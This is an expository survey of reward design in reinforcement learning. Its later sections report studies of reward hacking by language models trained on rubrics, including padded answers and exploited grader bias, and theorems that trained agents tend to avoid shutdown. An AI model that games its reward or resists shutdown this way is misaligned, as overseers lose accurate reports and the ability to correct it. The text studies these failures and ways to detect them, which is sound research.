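| Tune 2, then tune 1 | 5.3 | −5.3 | Yes |
| Tune 2 in both rooms | 10 | −10 | No |

Miura proves that this method works for any set of acceptable deterministic policies, provided no acceptable policy behaves exactly like an unacceptable one. Miura also proves that the method never needs more rewards than there are unacceptable policies. The method does not extend to agents that choose at random. A robot that tosses a coin in each room to choose its tune has returns of 5 and −5, which meet both minimums, although it plays the same tune in both rooms half the time. The method also gives the agent thresholds to meet, rather than a quantity to maximise. If an engineer added the two rewards together to train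 an ordinary reinforcement learner, every action would earn 0.

### When a single Markov reward is enough

Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis holds that all goals can be thought of as maximising the expected sum of a single number that the agent receives, its reward. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023) worked out the conditions under which this is true. They describe a goal as a set of preferences over histories and over gambles between them. One policy is better than another if the histories it produces are preferred at every length beyond some point.

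If these preferences satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's four axioms, a utility function u over histories represents them. The reward for each step can then be the amount by which the step raises u, but this reward may depend on everything that happened before. Bowling and colleagues add a fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference, which lets the reward depend only on the latest step. It requires that putting the same step t in front of two histories always multiplies the strength of the preference between them by γ(t), a number between 0 and 1 that can vary from step to step. If γ(t) is 1, the strength of the preference stays the same. Suppose an advertisement is such a step, and someone tosses a coin to choose between a film they love and one they dislike. If one of the films will start with the advertisement, the axiom requires that they not mind which.

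Preferences satisfy all five axioms if and only if there is a Markov reward r, with a discount γ for each kind of step, such that

u(t followed by h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h).

The rule about the tunes breaks the fifth axiom. Under that axiom, an earlier step can weaken or remove the preference between two continuations but can't reverse it, but the owner prefers tune 2 after tune 1 and tune 1 after tune 2. The example with the unreachable state contradicts the assumption that preferences between policies come from the histories they produce, because both policies produce the same history. It breaks none of the axioms.

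The axioms also help with goals that don't seem to be about states and actions. Suppose a delivery robot must earn as much as possible while using no more than 5 units of energy on average. Plan A earns 2 and uses 5, and plan B earns 10 and uses 8, so A is better because B breaks the limit. Now suppose a coin flip decides whether the robot carries out its plan or stays parked, which earns and uses nothing. The gamble with A earns 1 and uses 2.5 on average, and the gamble with B earns 5 and uses 4. Both are within the limit, so B is now better. This reversal violates independence, one of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, so no single reward can express the goal, no matter how much memory the designers add.

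Adding memory to the state sometimes lets a Markov reward express a dislike of risk. Bowling and colleagues describe an agent that receives 0 or 1 by chance, then chooses to receive 0 or 1, and wants a high average total with little variation. If it dislikes variation enough, it should always choose the opposite of what it got by chance, so that its total is always 1. No Markov reward over the original states can make that optimal, because the right choice depends on the earlier reward. A Markov reward can do so if the state includes the earlier reward.

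People also disagree about whether all goals should satisfy the axioms. Some philosophers and economists reject completeness, for reasons like those in the case of the Fabergé egg and the wedding album. Bowling and colleagues neither affirm nor refute the reward hypothesis as a whole, but they answer the objection that people are often irrational by arguing that a person may pursue a goal badly even though the goal satisfies the axioms. Abel and Ho treat the axioms as one choice among several, and list other ways to state goals that can express more than a Markov reward can. Some of these make planning harder. For example, the step-by-step calculation in value iteration doesn't work for goals with a strict order of priority.

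### What is optimal and what the agent does

All these results concern which policies have the highest return. Abel and colleagues explicitly set aside the effect of reward on learning. An agent's design and training determine whether it ever reaches the optimal policy.

Suppose the engineers fine the office robot for each press of the button. A fine of 0.5 reduces the value of pressing for ever from 8.1 to about 4, which is still more than the 1.6 from tidying, so the best policy stays the same. Tidying becomes optimal when the fine exceeds about 0.8. Whether the robot then changes its behaviour depends on how it works:

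- A signal planner goes back to tidying as soon as its model predicts the fine, unless it finds a way to press the button without paying.
- A stored-function planner that has been pressing the button changes as soon as the engineers write the fine into its rule. This works even if it has never paid a fine.
- A value planner changes once its learned estimates reflect the fine, which will usually take some fined presses.
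- A policy-gradient robot changes only if training continues and it presses the button during that training. If training has ended, the fine has no effect.

Conversely, potential-based shaping can change the trained agent even though it leaves the optimal policy unchanged. In the three-state example, an agent that has just started training gets 3.6 as soon as it reaches the doorway, whereas under the original reward it gets nothing until it finds the office. If training stops early, the two rewards may leave the agent with different policies. The course notes on reward shaping cite a result by Wiewiora (2003) that a learner gets the same benefit from adding the potential to its initial value estimates. On this view, shaping amounts to an initial guess about which states are good, which learning can correct. Other changes to the true reward can also help a limited learner, but they aren't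 guaranteed to preserve the optimal policy.

Abel and colleagues ran one learning experiment, in which an agent moved about a small grid with a goal and a fire and slipped sideways 35% of the time. They accepted only two policies, both very cautious. Next to the fire, the agent moves at right angles to the direct route and relies on slips to make progress. With a reward from their algorithm, Q-learning soon found one of these policies. With the usual reward of 1 for the goal and −1 for the fire, it settled slightly short of a match, over 50 runs of 250 episodes each. Abel and colleagues attribute the gap to the usual reward making somewhat different policies optimal. The designed reward also contained a lot of information about the desired policies, and a small grid is an easy case. The same result should not be expected elsewhere, since Metoyer's agents mostly failed to finish a task even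 though their reward made finishing it optimal.

| Change | Effect on what is optimal | Effect on a particular agent |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply every reward by a positive number | None; all policies keep their order | An agent that chooses partly at random becomes more or less consistent |
| Add a constant at every step | None if the task never ends; otherwise can favour longer or shorter episodes | An agent may start avoiding the end of an episode, or hurrying towards it |
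| Add γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), with Φ = 0 where episodes end | None; all policies keep their order | Learning may be faster or slower |
| Add a bonus for progress without a charge for going back | Can make going in circles optimal | A learner that finds the loop may never finish the task |
| Replace rewards with others in the same order, such as their square roots | Can change it, because the sizes of rewards matter | An agent may take more or fewer risks |
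| Change rewards for transitions that never occur in training | None in training, possibly large elsewhere | No effect on a policy-gradient agent; a planner that computes these rewards may act on them later |
| Fine an action | None if the optimal policy never takes it or the fine is too small | A policy-gradient agent must take the action in training to learn from the fine |
| Add memory to the state and reward the history | Can make rules such as "a different action in each state" optimal | The agent has more states to learn about |
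| Use several rewards, each with a minimum | Can separate any acceptable deterministic policies from the rest, unless two behave identically | The agent must be built to respect minimums, and may meet them by acting at random |
| Change the reward after a policy-gradient agent has finished training | Can change it | None until training resumes |

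## Checking a reward function that contains heuristics

The engineers could reward the office robot only for binned rubbish, or they could add small rewards for visiting new rooms, picking things up and keeping its battery charged. These added rewards are heuristics in the reward function. (A policy can contain heuristics too, but that is a separate matter.) Heuristics help an agent that learns slowly or explores badly, but they can mislead an agent that optimises them hard, and some failures occur only because the heuristics are there. Arguments about reward maximisers may therefore still apply to an agent with a richer reward, even though many of those arguments assume a single crude score.

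### Rewards found by search

In their experiments with learned rewards, Zheng and colleagues distinguish the extrinsic reward, which defines the task, from the intrinsic reward, which the agent learns from. In the terms used here, these are the true reward and the training reward. Designers usually make them the same. Satinder Singh, Richard Lewis and Andrew Barto proposed in 2009 that designers should instead look for whichever training reward leads a learning agent to collect the most true reward over its whole life, including its clumsy early period. This is the optimal reward problem. If η stands for the parameters of the training reward, the quantity to maximise is

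J(η) = the average, over random starting agents and random tasks, of the true reward collected in a lifetime.

A lifetime here is a full training run, which may contain hundreds of episodes. At first, researchers tried candidate rewards one after another, which limited them to simple ones such as a preference for certain objects. Zheng and colleagues used gradients instead. For example, the robot with one parameter θ bins rubbish half the time at θ = 0. With a step size of 0.1, a training reward of r for binning moves θ by 0.05r, which raises the probability of binning by about 0.0125r. If binning earns 1 of true reward, raising r by 1 increases the true reward expected from the next action by about 0.0125, so the method raises r. Their program computed this kind of gradient through many updates of a neural network, and used a learned estimate of the true reward for the rest of the lifetime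 after those updates.

In the Empty Rooms task, an agent looks for an invisible goal that stays in one place for a lifetime of 200 episodes and moves for the next lifetime. The agent starts each lifetime with a random policy, so only the reward function carries knowledge over. The learned reward function rewarded the agent for visiting new places until it found the goal, and then for going straight back to it. New agents learned faster from this reward than from the true reward, with or without a bonus for rarely visited places. The bonus kept drawing the agent away after it had found the goal.

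In another task, the agent had to collect a key before it could open any of three boxes. The key gave no reward, and agents trained on the true reward never learned to open a box. Agents trained on the learned reward came close to the best possible exploration. In a third task, two objects swapped their rewards every 250 episodes. The learned reward began to penalise the object the agent currently preferred a few episodes before the swap, which made the agent less committed to that object when the swap came.

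The learned rewards also worked for agents unlike those used to find them. Zheng and colleagues reversed the effects of the movement actions, added diagonal moves, and replaced the learning algorithm with Q-learning. In each case, new agents still learned from the same reward function, because it scored changes of state, whatever action caused them. RL², a method that carries over a trained policy instead of a reward, did better when nothing changed but badly once the actions were reversed.

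This is good evidence that a reward full of heuristics can teach better than the bare task reward. The set-up also protected the agents from bad heuristics in several ways. The outer search scored every reward function by the true reward, so it would have selected against a rule that kept agents from finishing the task. The reward function took the agent's whole lifetime so far as input, so it could stop rewarding exploration once the agent had explored enough. Performance dropped sharply when the input was only the current step. New tasks came from the same family as the old ones. A reward function built around a single goal would presumably teach an agent to ignore a second. Zheng and colleagues used small grids and ordinary learners, and did not test what a strong planner would do with these rewards.

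### A small reward for a useful step

The protection matters because a reward for a useful step can turn the step into a place to stop. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, show this with an environment that has only three states:

- The common state has a reward of 0. Each time the agent tries to move on from it, it succeeds with a small probability ε.
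- The instrumental goal has a reward of −1. From here the agent can move on for certain, or stay.
- The terminal goal has a large reward M. The agent then always returns to the common state.

The agent should maximise its average reward per step. Let M be 20 and ε be 1 in 100. An agent that always moves on spends an average of 100 steps in the common state, then one step in each of the other two. A round trip takes 102 steps on average and gives a total reward of 20 − 1 = 19, so the average reward is 19/102 ≈ 0.19 per step, which is the best possible. The worst possible is −1 per step, which the agent gets by going to the instrumental goal and staying there.

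Suppose the designers train the agent on a proxy reward that matches the true reward except that it gives 1 for the instrumental goal, a twentieth of the reward for the terminal goal. Under the proxy, the round trip earns 21/102 ≈ 0.21 per step, and staying at the instrumental goal earns 1 per step. An agent that maximises the proxy therefore stays there forever and gets the worst possible true reward.

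A much smaller bonus is enough to make the agent stay. If the proxy gives x for the instrumental goal, staying earns more per step when x > (x + 20)/102, which means x > 0.198, or about 1% of M. The danger comes from the wait before the agent can reach the terminal goal again. With a bonus of 1, staying earns more only if the average wait in the common state is longer than 19 steps. With ε at 1 in 10, the round trip takes 12 steps and earns 1.75 per step under the proxy, so the agent keeps making the trip and the bonus does no harm.

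Marklund and colleagues call the error behind such a bonus conflation of reward and value. The instrumental goal has a low reward but a high value, since 20 is one step away. Measured against the common state, its value is 18.6 and that of the terminal goal is 19.8. They define a proxy with degree of conflation β as one that is equivalent, up to shifting and positive scaling, to

(1 − β) × true reward + β × value.

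In this example, the agent gets stuck at the instrumental goal when β exceeds about 6%. The goal's proxy reward is about −0.02 when β is 5%, so the agent moves on, and 0.96 when β is 10%, so it stays. Their theorem shows that in this three-state environment, however small the degree of conflation, the agent stays at the instrumental goal if M is large enough and ε is small enough.

They name two conditions that make an environment sensitive to this: the agent can't return often to the states with high reward, and it can return often to some state with a high value but a reward well below average. They expect the problem in many larger environments but have proved it only for this one. They also say their definition of conflation is probably too strict to fit real reward models exactly.

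A real example comes from Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player climbs a ladder on the way to a key. In 2018 Borja Ibarz and colleagues trained an agent on a reward model fitted to human feedback. The model gave high reward while the agent climbed the ladder, and the trained agent stayed on the top rung indefinitely. The game set no limit on time spent on a ladder, but it ended once the player completed the level.

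Marklund and colleagues also imagine an AI therapist for people with obsessive-compulsive disorder. In treatment, patients practise resisting a compulsion for a minute, then for progressively longer. A reward model fitted to transcripts of good therapy would probably reward getting a patient through a short abstention. A cured patient leaves and brings no more reward, so a therapist that maximises this reward might keep the patient on one-minute exercises. A provider would notice and fix this, but the therapist could then keep patients at the next useful step instead.

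### How human choices mix value into reward

Marklund and colleagues trace the conflation of means and ends to the way people choose. For example, Alice may pick vegetables over ice cream because she likes them, or because she wants to stay healthy even though she dislikes them. An assistant that learns only that vegetables are good will cook more of them, even though she might have preferred a healthier ice cream.

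Reward models usually come from choices between short clips of behaviour. The standard method assumes that people prefer a clip in proportion to the rewards inside it:

probability of choosing clip 1 = σ(rewards in clip 1 − rewards in clip 2),

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any difference into a probability between 0 and 1. But a person who watches a robot reach the key will usually also think about what the robot can do next. Marklund and colleagues model this by adding the value of each clip's last state to the rewards that came before it.

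When people compare two clips that both start in the common state, one ending there and the other at the instrumental goal, they look ahead to the terminal goal and almost always pick the second, because its last state has a value 18.6 higher. The standard method doesn't account for looking ahead, so it can fit these choices only by giving the instrumental goal a reward 18.6 higher than the common state. Marklund and colleagues prove that with unlimited data of this kind (single steps from a shared starting state, with comparisons that link all the states), the learned reward equals the value function plus a constant. In the three-state example, an agent that maximises this learned reward gets 18.6 per step for staying at the instrumental goal and about 0.38 for the round trip.

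Longer clips show more of the real rewards, so the learned function becomes a mixture of reward and value. This helps little, because in the example even a 6% share of value is too much. The analysis assumes a model of human choice in which people know the value function exactly.

Scoring actions instead of states avoids the problem in principle. Researchers have found that people often give feedback on how good an action is compared with the best one available. Scored that way in the three-state example, moving on always gets 0 and staying at the instrumental goal gets −1.19 each time, so an agent gains nothing by stopping there. Potential-based shaping has the same advantage. Marklund and colleagues cite Bradley Knox and colleagues, who confirmed that this kind of reward leaves the optimal policies unchanged. Knox and colleagues also found that agents did poorly in a set of tasks when the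 learned reward only approximated this kind of reward.

### When a proxy can't be gamed

Heuristics can be added to a proxy reward to try to bring it so close to the true reward that the gap isn't worth exploiting. Skalse and colleagues worked out how small the gap has to be. They call a pair of rewards hackable if some change of policy raises the return from one and lowers the return from the other, and unhackable otherwise.

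They illustrate this with a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner values each clean room at 1.

| True reward (attic, bedroom, kitchen) | Proxy reward | Can the robot game it? |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0 | No |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | Yes: cleaning the attic alone beats cleaning the other two rooms |
| 1, 1.5, 2 | 1, 1, 1 | No |
| 1, 1.5, 3 | 1, 1, 1 | Yes: cleaning the attic and bedroom beats cleaning the kitchen, which is worth more |

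The proxy can safely leave things out if together they matter less than any single thing it includes. But the two safe proxies are safe only if the robot always or never cleans each room. In the first row, a robot that can choose at random might clean the kitchen every day and the attic on half the days, earning an average of 0.5 a day from the proxy and 1.5 from the true reward. If it stops cleaning the kitchen and cleans the attic on 60% of days, it earns 0.6 from each, so its proxy return rises while its true return falls by more than half.

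In the theorem mentioned earlier, Skalse and colleagues prove that, over the set of all stochastic policies, some change of policy raises the proxy return and lowers the true return unless the two rewards rank every policy alike or one of them is constant. The proof is short for policies that can remember a coin toss. Suppose the two rewards never disagree about a change of policy. Then some policy is best by both and some policy is worst by both. Mix them by tossing a biased coin at the start to choose which one to follow. Any third policy has the same proxy return as some mixture and the same true return as some mixture. If those mixtures picked the best policy 60% and 40% of the time, respectively, the 50% mixture would have a lower proxy return than the third policy and a higher true return, contradicting the assumption. So the two percentages must be equal for every policy, and the rewards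 rank all policies alike. Skalse and colleagues prove the result separately for policies without memory, and show that it still holds if the robot considers only policies close to the best for the proxy, or only policies that are almost deterministic.

If an agent chooses from a finite list of policies, and at least two of them behave differently, useful proxies that it can't game always exist. This is some help to designers who can restrict what the agent may do. But adding a few heuristics to a learned reward may still not make it safe to optimise without limit, because a richer reward can be closer to the true reward and still be hackable.

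Skalse and colleagues say their definition is arguably too strict because it counts a tiny loss of true reward the same as a disaster. They recommend treating a learned reward as a means of training a policy in a controlled setting, then checking the policy itself before using it.

### Where more optimisation starts to hurt

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure stops being a good measure when people make it a target. In reinforcement learning, it predicts that as the proxy return increases, the true return will first rise and then fall. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues, 2024) explains the turning point geometrically.

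Each policy corresponds to a list of weighted action frequencies, the same ones that the algorithm of Abel and colleagues uses. The possible lists form a solid shape with flat faces. The return is the sum of each frequency times its reward, so each reward function corresponds to a direction through the shape, and the proxy and the true reward differ by some angle. If the angle is less than 90°, a step in the proxy's direction also raises the true return. Once the path meets a face, the agent can raise the proxy return further only by moving along the face, which may lower the true return.

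A cleaning robot that divides its time between the kitchen, the bedroom and doing nothing is a simple case. Suppose the true reward for a full day is 2 in the kitchen and 1 in the bedroom, and the proxy has the two numbers the wrong way round. Idleness earns nothing. The shares of time must add up to 1, so only the differences between the rewards matter, and allowing for that, the two directions are 60° apart. If the robot always changes its habits in the direction that raises the proxy fastest, it goes through these stages:

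| Stage | Kitchen | Bedroom | Idle | Proxy return | True return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 20% | 20% | 60% | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| No idle time left | 20% | 80% | 0% | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| Best for the proxy | 0% | 100% | 0% | 2 | 1 |

At first the robot does the extra bedroom work in time it would have spent idle, so the owner gains. Once it has no idle time left, it can do more bedroom work only by doing less kitchen work, and the owner loses. The rewards are the same throughout, but by then the robot has run out of improvements that both rewards favour.

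Karwowski and colleagues turned this into a stopping rule. The designer needs an upper limit θ on the angle between the proxy and the true reward. Training should stop when the gain in proxy return per unit of distance moved through the shape falls below sin θ times the gain from moving freely in the proxy's direction. In the example, sliding along the face raises the proxy half as fast as before. With θ at 60°, sin θ is 0.87, so training stops as soon as the robot's idle time is gone, and the robot keeps a true return of 1.2. With θ at 20°, sin θ is 0.34, so training continues. This is correct because the slide is at 60° to the proxy, so a true reward within 20° of the proxy would still rise along it.

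If the proxy had been right all along, the robot that stopped early would have earned only 1.8 out of a possible 2. In the paper's experiments, the rule prevented every drop in true return, but it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the size and type of environment. The guarantee fails if the designer's limit on the angle is too low. Estimating both the angle and the frequencies takes a lot of resources in large environments.

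Drops in true reward occurred in 19.3% of experiments, which used random pairs of rewards at varying distances from each other in small grids, trees and randomly generated environments. That rate can't be applied to carefully designed rewards, but drops were less likely when the angle between the two rewards was small and more likely under greater optimisation. A heuristic that brings the proxy nearer to the true reward should therefore delay the turning point, and one that moves the proxy away should make it come sooner.

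### Measurements on language models

The best evidence on rewards optimised at scale comes from language models. In 2023 Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton used a large reward model (the "gold" reward) in place of human judges, fitted smaller reward models to its judgements, and trained language models to maximise the smaller models' rewards. According to *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), the gold reward at first rose in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far the trained model's answers had moved from the original model's, and then declined. Larger reward models and more data made the decline gentler. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that refitting the reward model to new human feedback also slows the decline, though each round helps less.

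Those reward models gave one score to a whole answer. Many researchers now use rubrics, which come much closer to a reward made of heuristics. Each question has its own rubric, a list of weighted criteria such as "advises seeing a doctor if the fever lasts three days". A second language model checks the answer against each criterion, and the reward is usually the share of the total weight that the answer earned.

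Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a small model on medical and scientific questions with either a weak or a strong grader. The weak grader agreed with a panel of three frontier models on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of scientific ones, and the strong grader agreed with the panel on 92% of both. Every 25 training steps, they computed the share of criteria for which the model had just begun to earn credit that all three panel members rejected.

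With the weak grader, that share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science. With the strong grader, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend. On a separate medical benchmark, the model trained by the weak grader did best at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the model trained by the strong grader was still improving when training ended. The better grader delayed the turning point past the end of this run, but its model still earned undeserved credit throughout.

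The graders' mistakes fell into three groups of similar size. They gave credit when an answer met only part of a criterion that asked for several things, when it only implied the required claim, and when it covered the right topic without making the exact claim. The weak grader made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the strong one, in nearly the same proportions. More training produced more mistakes of the same types.

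Mahmoud and colleagues then ruled out grader error as far as they could. With the strong grader, judges who used the rubric still preferred the trained model, while judges who saw no rubric preferred the original one. The trained model's answers had become more complete, but less accurate, less concise and less relevant. A rubric mostly lists things an answer should contain, so it leaves out much of what makes an answer bad, just as the cleaning robot's proxy leaves out the kitchen.

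*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) partly blames adding criteria together. In its medical experiments, a 4-billion-parameter model's rubric score rose from 26.6 to 32.1, while its score on doctor-written criteria not used in training fell from 54.1 to 26.0. The trained model wrote almost 11,000 characters in response to "My baby has a fever" and met neither of the doctors' two criteria, one of which was that the answer shouldn't bury the advice to seek care.

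If a reward function sums its criteria, meeting one criterion adds the same reward whether or not the answer meets the others. The model can therefore make up for a wrong decision about urgency, which is hard to get right, by adding many easy reminders, such as to drink water. The fix is to group the criteria and reward a group only if the answer meets all of its criteria. Suppose there are ten criteria of equal weight, and three form a group. Under a sum, raising the chance of meeting one criterion by a small amount δ raises the expected reward by 0.1δ. In the group, the same improvement adds 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.2 × δ = 0.012δ if the model meets each of the other two criteria 20% of the time, and 0.24δ if it meets each of them 90% of the time. Grouping therefore mainly rewards the model for finishing groups it has nearly completed.

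Grouping the same criteria without rewording them recovered about a third of the loss. A fuller version, which also gives no credit for a group if the answer makes a named error such as delaying urgent care, raised the score on the doctors' criteria to 36.8 and the rubric score to 35.0. Cutting the answers by 42% recovered almost nothing, so length was a symptom of the problem. Adding up the criteria can't fully explain the loss either, since the best version still scored far below the untrained model's 54.1. The untrained model reached that score partly by giving cautious answers that missed most of the rubric. The models tested were small, and a language model did the scoring, even on the doctors' criteria.

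The harm also depended on the subject. Judges without a rubric preferred the original model in medicine and the trained one in writing and dialogue, and they disagreed in science. A sum of heuristics probably does the least harm where no single criterion decides whether an answer is good.

Adding criteria to a rubric doesn't average away the grader's bias. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats the grader's score as the true reward plus bias and random noise. The bias includes preferences for things like long answers, flattery, and answers that claim to be correct. Random errors tend to cancel over thirty criteria, but a preference for long answers may shift all thirty scores in the same direction, and training will then increase whatever the grader prefers.

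Most attempts to prevent this act during training, according to *RubricArmor* (2026), which instead repairs faulty rubrics beforehand. One method used during training leaves out a random part of the rubric at every step, so that the model isn't always optimising the same criteria.

### What heuristics remove, delay and create

Heuristics in a reward function can help an agent find a distant reward that it would otherwise miss, and they can delay the point at which a proxy stops being a good guide. They do nothing to prevent tampering, which bypasses whatever rule the designers wrote.

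| Failure | Effect of putting heuristics in the reward | How it shows |
|---|---|---|
| The agent never finds a distant reward | Removed, if the heuristics mark the way | Agents trained on the bare task reward stay near zero while others learn |
| The true return falls while the proxy rises | Delayed, if the heuristics bring the proxy nearer to the true reward | The training score climbs after an independent measure has levelled off or dropped |
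| The agent settles on a useful step | Created, if the agent can collect the payment repeatedly | Reward keeps arriving and the agent finishes fewer tasks |
| The agent makes up for a crucial failure with easy successes | Created by adding criteria together | Answers get longer and cover more, and do worse on criteria kept out of training |
| The agent profits from the grader's mistakes | Often made worse, since each criterion is one more thing to misjudge | A stronger grader rejects a growing share of newly earned credit |
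| A rule of thumb stops being true | Created | Performance drops in places where the rule's assumption fails, such as a room with two goals |

Detecting most of these signs requires a second measure that the agent hasn't trained on. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) suggests giving the model unfamiliar questions every 20 training steps, scoring the answers with both the training grader and a stronger grader from another family of models, and tracking the gap. Mahmoud and colleagues found a signal that needs no second grader. They had the model write answers with the rubric in view, then compared the probability it assigned to those answers with and without the rubric. As long as training teaches the model the rubric's criteria, the two probabilities move closer together. With the weak grader, they stopped doing so in the middle of training, within 100 steps of the point where the panel's scores peaked.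 The training score was still at or near its highest at the end, so it didn't reveal the problem.

Some faults can be found before training starts. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* reports a test in which researchers edited the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and recorded how the reward changed. Naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important piece of advice lowered it by 0.9, about as much as a harmless rewording could change it. For an agent that acts over many steps, the corresponding test is to list the states it can return to quickly, divide the reward for each loop by the number of steps in it, and compare the result with the reward per step for doing the whole task. In the three-state example, the loop gives 1 per step and the whole task gives 0.21, which shows where the agent will stop.

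## Checking whether the argument from power-seeking applies to a learned goal

Designers can read the reward function they gave a cleaning robot and remove a bad bonus, but they can't do that with a learned goal, because nobody wrote it down. The argument from power-seeking is meant to cover such cases. It holds that an agent will probably do better at almost any goal if it keeps running and keeps its options open, so we should expect it to resist being switched off. Theorems support parts of this argument, but whether they apply to a given agent depends on what they count.

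### What "most reward functions" counts

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) describes a small world in which an agent makes one irreversible choice. It can enter a left room, a right room, or a shutdown state that it never leaves. The right room has two states, and the agent can stay in either indefinitely. The left room also has two, but the agent can stay in only one of them and has to return to it after each step into the other.

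They define the power of a state as the average, over many reward functions, of the best reward per step the agent could get from then on. If we draw the reward of every state independently and evenly between 0 and 1, shutdown has a power of 1/2, the average of a single draw. A state in the right-hand room has a power of 2/3, the average of the better of two draws. With a discount factor of 0.9, the state in the left-hand room where the agent can stay has a power of 0.59.

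These numbers depend on how we draw the rewards. If we only consider reward functions that reward being shut down, shutdown becomes the most powerful state. Turner and colleagues therefore count reward functions instead of averaging over them. They take any reward function and list every way of assigning the same rewards to the states. If one of these versions makes it better to go left than right, swapping the rewards of the left-hand states with those of their counterparts on the right gives a version that makes it better to go right. Different versions stay different after the swap, so the versions that favour the left can't outnumber those that favour the right.

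So "most" means at least half of the ways of reassigning the same numbers. Each way counts once, however unlikely any engineer would be to write it. Turner and colleagues point out that some versions may be likelier than others in practice, and that designers usually try to specify a good reward function. (They add that it may be hard to find versions that don't reward harmful power-seeking.)

The shutdown result applies to agents that maximise their average reward over unlimited time, which corresponds to a discount factor approaching 1. If such an agent could settle in several states, then for any given one of them, most reward functions lead it to settle elsewhere. In Pac-Man, the "game over" screen is one state, and a player who stays alive can reach thousands of others, so most reward functions favour avoiding the ghost in front of the player.

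Seeking power isn't always optimal for most reward functions. In one example, an action leads to a state with a power of 0.75 and the alternative leads to one with 0.67, but the first action is optimal for only a third of reward functions because it is a detour for the rest.

### Agents that do not optimise

Trained agents are rarely optimal, but Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, showed that the counting argument does not require optimality. They reduce Pac-Man to three endings: death by the ghost, an apple and a cherry. There are six ways to assign the values 10, 5 and 0 to these endings. The ghost is worth most in two of them and least in two others. An agent that always picks the best ending therefore survives in four of the six cases, and so does one that always picks the worst.

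The decision need not involve values. Suppose a program has a dial numbered 1 to 6 and goes to the ghost only when the dial is at 1. It survives at five of the six settings. Turner and Tadepalli call a decision process retargetable if some way of changing the settings makes it choose something else wherever it had chosen the ghost. A program that goes to the ghost whatever its settings are is not retargetable. If there are n such changes, and no two of them ever produce the same new setting, then at least n settings lead elsewhere for each one that leads to the ghost. In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, they consider five possible first moves. A program that takes the move with the highest immediate reward goes down first under at most a fifth of the ways of assigning the rewards.

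When the process is a training method, its settings include the reward function that engineers choose. The theorem then describes what the method would produce for most other reward functions, so we can infer little about the chosen one unless it is typical. A trained network also need not pursue its training reward, so before applying the argument to it, we need to know which goals training on a single reward function might produce.

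### Goals that fit the training data

In goal misgeneralisation, an agent competently pursues an unintended goal in a new situation although it received correct feedback throughout training. The standard example is CoinRun, where the agent ended up running past the coin. Thorstad (2026) recounts two others in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to open chests with keys, and where keys were plentiful it collected them and ignored the chests. Shah and colleagues describe an agent that learned to harvest trees where there were many, then chopped as fast as it could in new places until none were left.

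Krakovna and Kramar divide an agent's states into those it visited during training and those it didn't. Their training-compatible goal set contains every reward function under which the trained agent's action in each visited state is the best one available.

The set for CoinRun includes reaching the coin, reaching the end of the level, and much stranger goals. For example, a function could reward reaching the coin in every training level and reward standing still in levels where the coin is somewhere else. The definition doesn't limit the rewards of unvisited states, and the proof about shutdown depends on that lack of a limit.

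### The shutdown proof

Suppose the trained agent reaches a state it has never visited, where one action shuts it down and the others keep it running. Krakovna and Kramar assume in their proof that no reward is negative and that the agent collects the reward for shutdown only once. Other states may be recurrent, meaning the agent can keep returning to them and collect their reward each time.

1. Count the visits. The discounted visit count V of a recurrent state adds up the agent's expected visits, multiplying each by the discount factor γ once for every step of delay after the first. If the agent can get there on the next step and stay, V = 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 when γ is 0.9. As γ approaches 1, V grows without limit, so it exceeds 1 once γ is high enough.
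2. Take a goal that makes shutdown the best choice. Let it give x for shutdown and y for the recurrent state. Settling in the recurrent state is worth V × y, so x must be at least that much. Since V is greater than 1, x is greater than y.
3. Swap the two rewards. Settling is now worth V × x and shutdown only y, so shutdown is no longer the best choice.
4. Check that the new goal still fits the training data. It does, because the swap changed only the rewards of states that the agent never visited.
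5. Repeat the swap with each of the n recurrent states whose visit count exceeds 1. Every goal that favours shutdown then yields n goals that avoid it. None of these is counted twice, since the state that took over the reward for shutdown now has the highest reward in the group, which shows which swap produced the goal.

For every goal in the set that favours shutdown, at least n goals therefore avoid it, where n is the number of recurrent states. This means at least n/(n + 1) of the goals avoid shutdown, which is half with one recurrent state and 90% with nine. If training picks a goal from the set uniformly at random, the learned goal avoids shutdown with at least that probability.

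For example, suppose the office robot arrives in a new building, where it can either accept being switched off or go to a room and stay there. With a discount factor of 0.9, a goal that gives 0.8 for shutdown and 0.05 for the room makes shutdown better, since 0.8 is more than the room's total value of 10 × 0.05 = 0.5. If the two rewards are swapped, shutdown is worth 0.05 and the room is worth 8.

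Now suppose that x and y are independent and equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. Shutdown is best only if x is greater than 10y. For a given x, the probability that y is below x/10 is x/10. Averaged over all values of x, this gives 1/20, so shutdown is optimal for 5% of goals. The theorem guarantees only that at least half of the goals avoid shutdown, because it has to hold whatever numbers we assign.

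### How the set-up affects the result

Small changes to this example move the 5% a long way. Each row below changes one thing.

| Version of the example | Share of goals for which shutdown is best |
|---|---|
| One room, discount factor 0.9, rewards from 0 to 1, shutdown pays once | 5% |
| Discount factor 0.5 | 25% |
| Discount factor 0.99 | 0.5% |
| Two rooms to choose from | 0.3% |
| Shutdown pays its reward at every later step | 50% |
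| Rewards from −1 to 1 | 50% |
| Rewards from −1 to 0 | 95% |

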